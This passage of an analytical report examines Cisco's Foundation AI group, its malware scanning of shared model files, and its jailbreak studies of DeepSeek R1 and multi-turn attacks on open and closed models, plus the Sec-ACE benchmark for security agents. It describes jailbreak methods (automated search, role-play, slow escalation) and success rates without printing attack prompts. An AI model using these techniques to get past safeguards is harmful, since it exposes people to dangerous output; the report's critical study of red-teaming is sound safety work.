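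Cisco's claims for its reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, were less consistent. In its April 2025 post, Cisco said the model outperformed others "three orders of magnitude larger", which would mean models with about 8 trillion parameters. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, published in January 2026, says that the model matched on security tests the performance of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is about nine times larger. Cisco's press release for the April launch also called the model released that day a reasoning model, but the launch post called it a base model and said the reasoning model would come later.

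Accounts of the base model's training data also differ. The launch post describes the data as publicly available, while the January report calls it proprietary. Both could be true if Foundation AI compiled its own collection from public pages. Downloading the model does not let outsiders check what data it was trained on.

The models in these comparisons all date from 2024, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since. The results are good evidence that specialized training helps a small model, but weak evidence that a security team should choose Foundation-sec-8b over the best current alternative. The model's more lasting advantage is that a team can run it privately and at low cost. Cisco uses a later version in Identity Intelligence, which its blog calls the company's first product with a customer feature powered entirely by an in-house model.

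### Scanning model files

Foundation AI's work on protecting AI includes checking the files developers use to share models. Some common formats can contain code as well as the model's parameters, and a computer may run that code when it opens the file. An attacker can hide malicious software this way in what looks like an ordinary model. According to the launch post, the team learned at Robust Intelligence how much this worried security chiefs.

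Its scanner, Cerberus, monitors Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. As Cisco describes the process, Hugging Face notifies Cerberus when someone updates a repository. Cerberus then inspects the files, partly by running them in isolation, and sends Cisco's security products a report on any risks. Cisco says those products can block a known malicious file even if it arrives in a ZIP file on a shared drive or as an email attachment.

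Foundation AI also improved ClamAV, a free antivirus program. Cisco reported that ClamAV could now detect this kind of hidden code in common model formats within milliseconds. Cisco also says it provides malware scanning for every public file on Hugging Face. The scans address a different problem from AI validation, since a file can be free of malicious code and still contain a model that is easy to jailbreak.

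### Where the team is now

Both founders went to Cisco. Constellation Research's undated profile, *Yaron Singer*, lists Singer as vice president of engineering for AI. Oshiba became a director of engineering for AI in September 2024, according to The Org's *Kojin Oshiba*. Gold House's more recent profile, *Kojin Oshiba*, says he leads Cisco's "AI organization". This is probably one unit rather than all of Cisco's AI work, since Sampath runs the AI software and platform group.

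Besides Singer, at least two of TAP's seven authors have worked on Foundation AI's research. Paul Kassianik is the first author of *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025), which describes the group's first model. Amin Karbasi was writing for the group as recently as December 2, 2026, when Yang and Karbasi (2026) introduced its new test for cybersecurity agents in *Sec-ACE*. The 2025 NIST taxonomy lists Hyrum Anderson under Cisco, and the January 2026 report on the reasoning model acknowledges his support, but neither establishes his current job. The current positions of the other three, Anay Mehrotra, Manolis Zampetakis and Blaine Nelson, are unclear.

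Cisco also has an internal Responsible AI Committee, but there is no documented link between it and the former Robust Intelligence team. When Gillis wrote that the purchase reinforced Cisco's "dedication to responsible AI", he was describing products for customers. Cisco's page on Foundation AI places the group within Cisco Security and does not mention the committee.

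## Tests of AI models published since the purchase

Four months after the purchase, Singer, Karbasi and Kassianik worked with three University of Pennsylvania researchers to test R1, a new reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 had attracted worldwide attention because it rivaled leading American models and had reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. On January 31, 2025, Cisco announced that the team's automated attack had succeeded on all 50 harmful requests it tried.

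### Fifty requests to DeepSeek R1

The team drew the requests at random from HarmBench, a public set that Mazeika and colleagues had built for comparing attacks. HarmBench has 510 requests, but 110 involve images, so the team drew from the other 400. Software searched for a jailbreak for each request, using a newer method than TAP. The researchers set the models' temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word and keeps its replies nearly the same from run to run. Software then detected refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

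The table shows results for five of the six models. The sixth was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each result, the range of true success rates that are consistent with a result from only 50 requests.

| Model | Successes out of 50 | Attack success rate | Plausible true rate |
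|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

If attacks on R1 had a true success rate of 93%, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be about 2.7% (0.93⁵⁰). That chance shrinks quickly at lower rates, so R1's true rate is unlikely to be much below 93%. The upper end of the range for o1-preview is 40%, so R1 was clearly easier to attack.

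R1 and Llama 3.1 were only two requests apart. For a model with a true attack success rate of 96%, all 50 attacks would succeed about 13% of the time, so the test can't show that R1 was worse than Llama. It also doesn't show a clear difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which were five requests apart. Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". That is true of Claude and o1-preview, but much less so of Llama and GPT-4o, as readers pointed out in the comments under the post.

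These ranges account only for the random selection of requests, not for grading errors. Cisco also described a success as an "affirmative answer", which may still contain nothing useful to a criminal. The post included no sample answers and too little detail about the attack for anyone to repeat it, though Cisco promised a follow-up.

### Did cheap training weaken R1?

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-saving methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results; self-checking through step-by-step reasoning; and distillation, which trains a smaller model on a large model's output.

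Comparing the six models can't isolate the effect of a training method, because they came from five companies and differed in size, training data and safety training as well as cost. To isolate it, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, give both the same safety training, and use the method on only one.

The results don't fit the explanation well either. Llama 3.1 405B was expensive to train and is not a reasoning model, yet it did almost as badly as R1. O1-preview, which OpenAI had also taught to reason using reinforcement learning, resisted attacks best. DeepSeek may simply have put little work into safety. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, describes R1 as a model without extensive safety training.

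Comparisons with DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model built on the same base as R1, provide some better evidence that reasoning training played a part. *Thoughtology* also reports signs that R1 was much less safe than V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), V3 gave safe answers to 67% of HarmBench requests and R1 to 35%, both without any outside filter. R1's score rose to 58% when the graders saw only its final answers, so much of the unsafe material was in its reasoning. But the two models' training after the base model also differed in other ways, and this comparison can't identify which difference mattered.

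### DeepSeek's figures and other tests

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025). The safety section of its R1 paper, published in Nature in September 2025, is the closest thing to a reply.

DeepSeek runs a filter around R1 in its own service. Software checks each user's message against a list of keywords, then sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. With the filter, R1's HarmBench score rose from 35% to 89.3%, above the 84% that DeepSeek measured for o1. People who download R1 don't get this filter, and DeepSeek advised developers to build something similar. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) repeats that advice. DeepSeek and Cisco therefore agreed that R1 needed safeguards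 outside the model.

DeepSeek blamed R1's low score partly on copyright requests, such as one for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. These make up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests, so they can't account for all of the 65% that R1 failed. They may not have affected Cisco's result, because Cisco's sample covered only six of HarmBench's seven harm categories and the missing one could be copyright.

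A more serious problem is that R1 apparently failed most of HarmBench without any jailbreak, since DeepSeek ran its jailbreak tests separately. Cisco's 100% would then include requests that R1 would have answered anyway. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises a related concern about other jailbreak studies. When models answer a large share of the requests without a jailbreak, either the models are very unsafe or the requests are a poor test of safety, and readers can't tell which from the success rate alone.

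Other groups also found R1 easy to attack. Futurism reported that the security company Adversa AI had reached the same conclusion, and SecurityWeek mentioned several other firms. None of them repeated Cisco's test on the same requests, but together their findings make it unlikely that Cisco's result was a fluke. Later models were also vulnerable. Pelrine's *Security Stress Test* reported that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

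Cisco had a commercial interest in the finding. Its post recommended that companies buy guardrails from a third party, and Cisco had announced AI Defense the same month. But three of the six researchers worked at a university, and anyone can download R1 and HarmBench. The other groups' results support the main finding, but they don't support Cisco's explanation for it.

### Single prompts and whole conversations

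An attacker whose first prompt fails can rephrase it, add context or approach the subject gradually. Cisco's AI threat research team, which is separate from Foundation AI, measured how much this helps. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used AI Validation, the part of AI Defense that closely matches Robust Intelligence's old product. It is unclear whether any of the researchers had worked at the startup.

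Each model received 1,024 single prompts. In a separate test, an attacker model held conversations of about five to ten turns, adapting its messages to the replies. This test used 96 harmful goals and five strategies for each, such as role-play or slow escalation.

| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
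| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Chang and colleagues concluded that conversations were two to ten times as effective as single prompts, but much of this increase could come from having more attempts. Single prompts succeeded 13% of the time on average. If every message in a conversation had the same independent chance, at least one would succeed about 50% of the time in five turns and 75% in ten. The measured average for conversations was 64%, which is within that range. Real attempts aren't independent, and Gemma's rate rose far less than this calculation predicts, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from clever conversation and how much from trying again. The distinction may not matter to a company running a chatbot,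 since real attackers can try again too.

The grading is a weaker point. GPT-3.5 Turbo both conducted the attacks and judged whether they worked. Chang and colleagues said this "ensured objective, automated assessment", but GPT-3.5 Turbo had been a poor evaluator in the TAP experiments, and it was an old model by late 2025.

The sample size is also unclear. Chang and colleagues reported 499 conversations across all models, but testing 96 goals with five strategies each would take 480 conversations for a single model. If 499 is the total, each model had only about 62 conversations, and a rate near 50% could be off by 12 percentage points. If 499 is the number per model, the margin of error is about four points.

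The team attributed the differences between models to their developers' priorities, and credited Google's attention to safety for Gemma's low rate in conversations. This explanation has the same flaw as the one for R1. Gemma-3-1B, with one billion parameters, was by far the smallest model tested and may have been less able to follow a complicated conversation. Chang and colleagues proposed comparing different sizes of the same model.

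### The ranking of closed models

In May 2026 the team extended this work to closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models or settings from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each and made 6,986 attacks through conversations, about 466 per model. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations. The table shows eight of the 15.

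| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The ranking changed considerably between single prompts and conversations. GPT-5.4 was among the most resistant models to single prompts but only tenth of 15 in conversations, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite rose from twelfth to first. A company that chooses a model by its single-prompt score could therefore pick one that does badly against a persistent attacker.

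Success rates against all three Nova models were 26 to 35 points lower in conversations than with single prompts. Continuing a conversation can't make a model safer, because an attacker could always begin with the prompt that works on its own. The two tests probably used requests or attacks of different difficulty. If so, some of the increases for other models may also reflect the choice of prompts. Conley and Chang said that their team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and that the results were not estimates of how often attacks succeed in real life.

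Small differences in the ranking mean little. For a rate p measured on n attacks, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 466 attacks and a rate of 12%, the margin is about three percentage points either way. Six of the models had conversation rates between 11.2% and 13.5%, so their order could easily change in another run. Figures for particular subjects are even less reliable, because most are based on five attacks per model.

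Attack success depended much more on the model than on the attacker's strategy. Each of the five strategies had an average success rate between 20% and 30% across all the models. Within each strategy, success rates differed by at least 79 percentage points between the most and least resistant models.

The best-controlled comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. In the same tests, turning reasoning on cut the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. This is evidence against assuming that a reasoning model must be easier to jailbreak, as readers of Cisco's post about R1 might, but it doesn't prove that reasoning protects models in general. A safety score for Grok 4.1 Fast is also of little use without the reasoning setting.

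Conley and Chang tested the models without the instructions and filters that companies usually add to finished products. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang said that guardrails, which Cisco sells, "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

The conflict of interest is harder to discount in these two studies than in the R1 test because Cisco used its own prompts and employed all the authors. *Proprietary Problems* takes its success labels from an earlier Cisco process without explaining how much of the grading people did. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* warns in a disclaimer that the judge model may make errors and that the results may be hard to repeat. It also promotes "the value of professional AI security solutions". IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) called Cisco "the vendor" and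 noted that the company had used its own product for the tests.

Independent research supports the general finding. Chang and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and others in which attacks that adapted to the target succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 defenses, while fixed attacks often had success rates near zero. Cisco's exact rates and rankings still depend on its unpublished prompts and grading.

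### Sec-ACE, a test of security agents

Foundation AI's Sec-ACE, released on December 2, 2026, measures how well AI agents do security work, including attacking systems, investigating break-ins and repairing faults. An agent gets a goal and an isolated workspace, chooses its own tools, and continues until it submits an answer, gives up or reaches a resource limit. The 1,294 tasks fall into four groups. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026) gives the size of each group and the leading model.

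| Work | Tasks | How Sec-ACE grades it | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | 850 | The agent must find an exact piece of hidden text, the "flag" | GPT-6 Cyber, 78.9% |
| Attacks on running systems | 229 | The agent must find a flag or complete the set objective | GPT-6 Cyber, 86.9% |
| Investigating intrusions | 37 scenarios with 325 questions | An answer key | Claude Opus 5.5, 76.6% |
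| Repairing vulnerabilities | 178 | A judge model compares the repair with the published security advisory | Claude Fable 5.1, 74.7% |

Grading the first three groups mostly means checking a fixed answer, which avoids most of the trouble that judge models cause in jailbreak tests. Repairs are harder to grade because a language model can accept a patch that leaves the fault unfixed or breaks another part of the program. Yang and Karbasi therefore also report whether a known attack still works after the repair and whether the program passes hidden tests, where such checks exist. The main score still depends on the judge model. *CWE-bench* (2026), a similar test from October, counts a repair only if it blocks the attack and leaves the program working. It also keeps 150 of its 250 tasks private so that developers can't train models on them.

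Yang and Karbasi tested 28 models and reported that none led in every group or solved more than 79% of the capture-the-flag puzzles. But ten models have no results for offensive tasks, in eight cases because the provider refused such tasks or did not serve them. These ten models have seven of the eight best scores for investigating intrusions.

The offensive ranking therefore covers only 18 models and leaves out most of the models that were best at investigation. One of the missing models might have beaten GPT-6 Cyber. Scoring them zero would treat a provider's policy as a lack of skill. Averaging each model's scores over the tasks it attempted would also be misleading, because the models attempted different tasks. Models can be compared fairly only within one group of tasks, among those that attempted it.

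Yang and Karbasi's results run only to November 10 and depend on the tools and resources the agents had, so 79% is not a general limit on what AI can do in offensive security. On the day of Sec-ACE's release, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network yet built by Britain's AI Security Institute.

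In Sec-ACE, more expensive models did not reliably perform better. The average cost per capture-the-flag puzzle ranged from 6 cents to $3.84 across models, and the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the puzzles, more than any of the three most expensive. Models that were good at attacking weren't necessarily good at defending. The best score on questions about hunting for threats in Windows activity records was only 64.3%.

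Cisco has less to gain from particular results here than in its jailbreak studies, but it isn't neutral. It develops its own security models, and it had announced weeks earlier that AI Defense would use Anthropic's Mythos. Ashish Goel, a Stanford professor, said in a comment Cisco published with the release that people independent of the model developers should maintain such tests and that Cisco was well placed to do so. Cisco has published the code and a leaderboard, so outsiders can rerun the tasks and check the grading.
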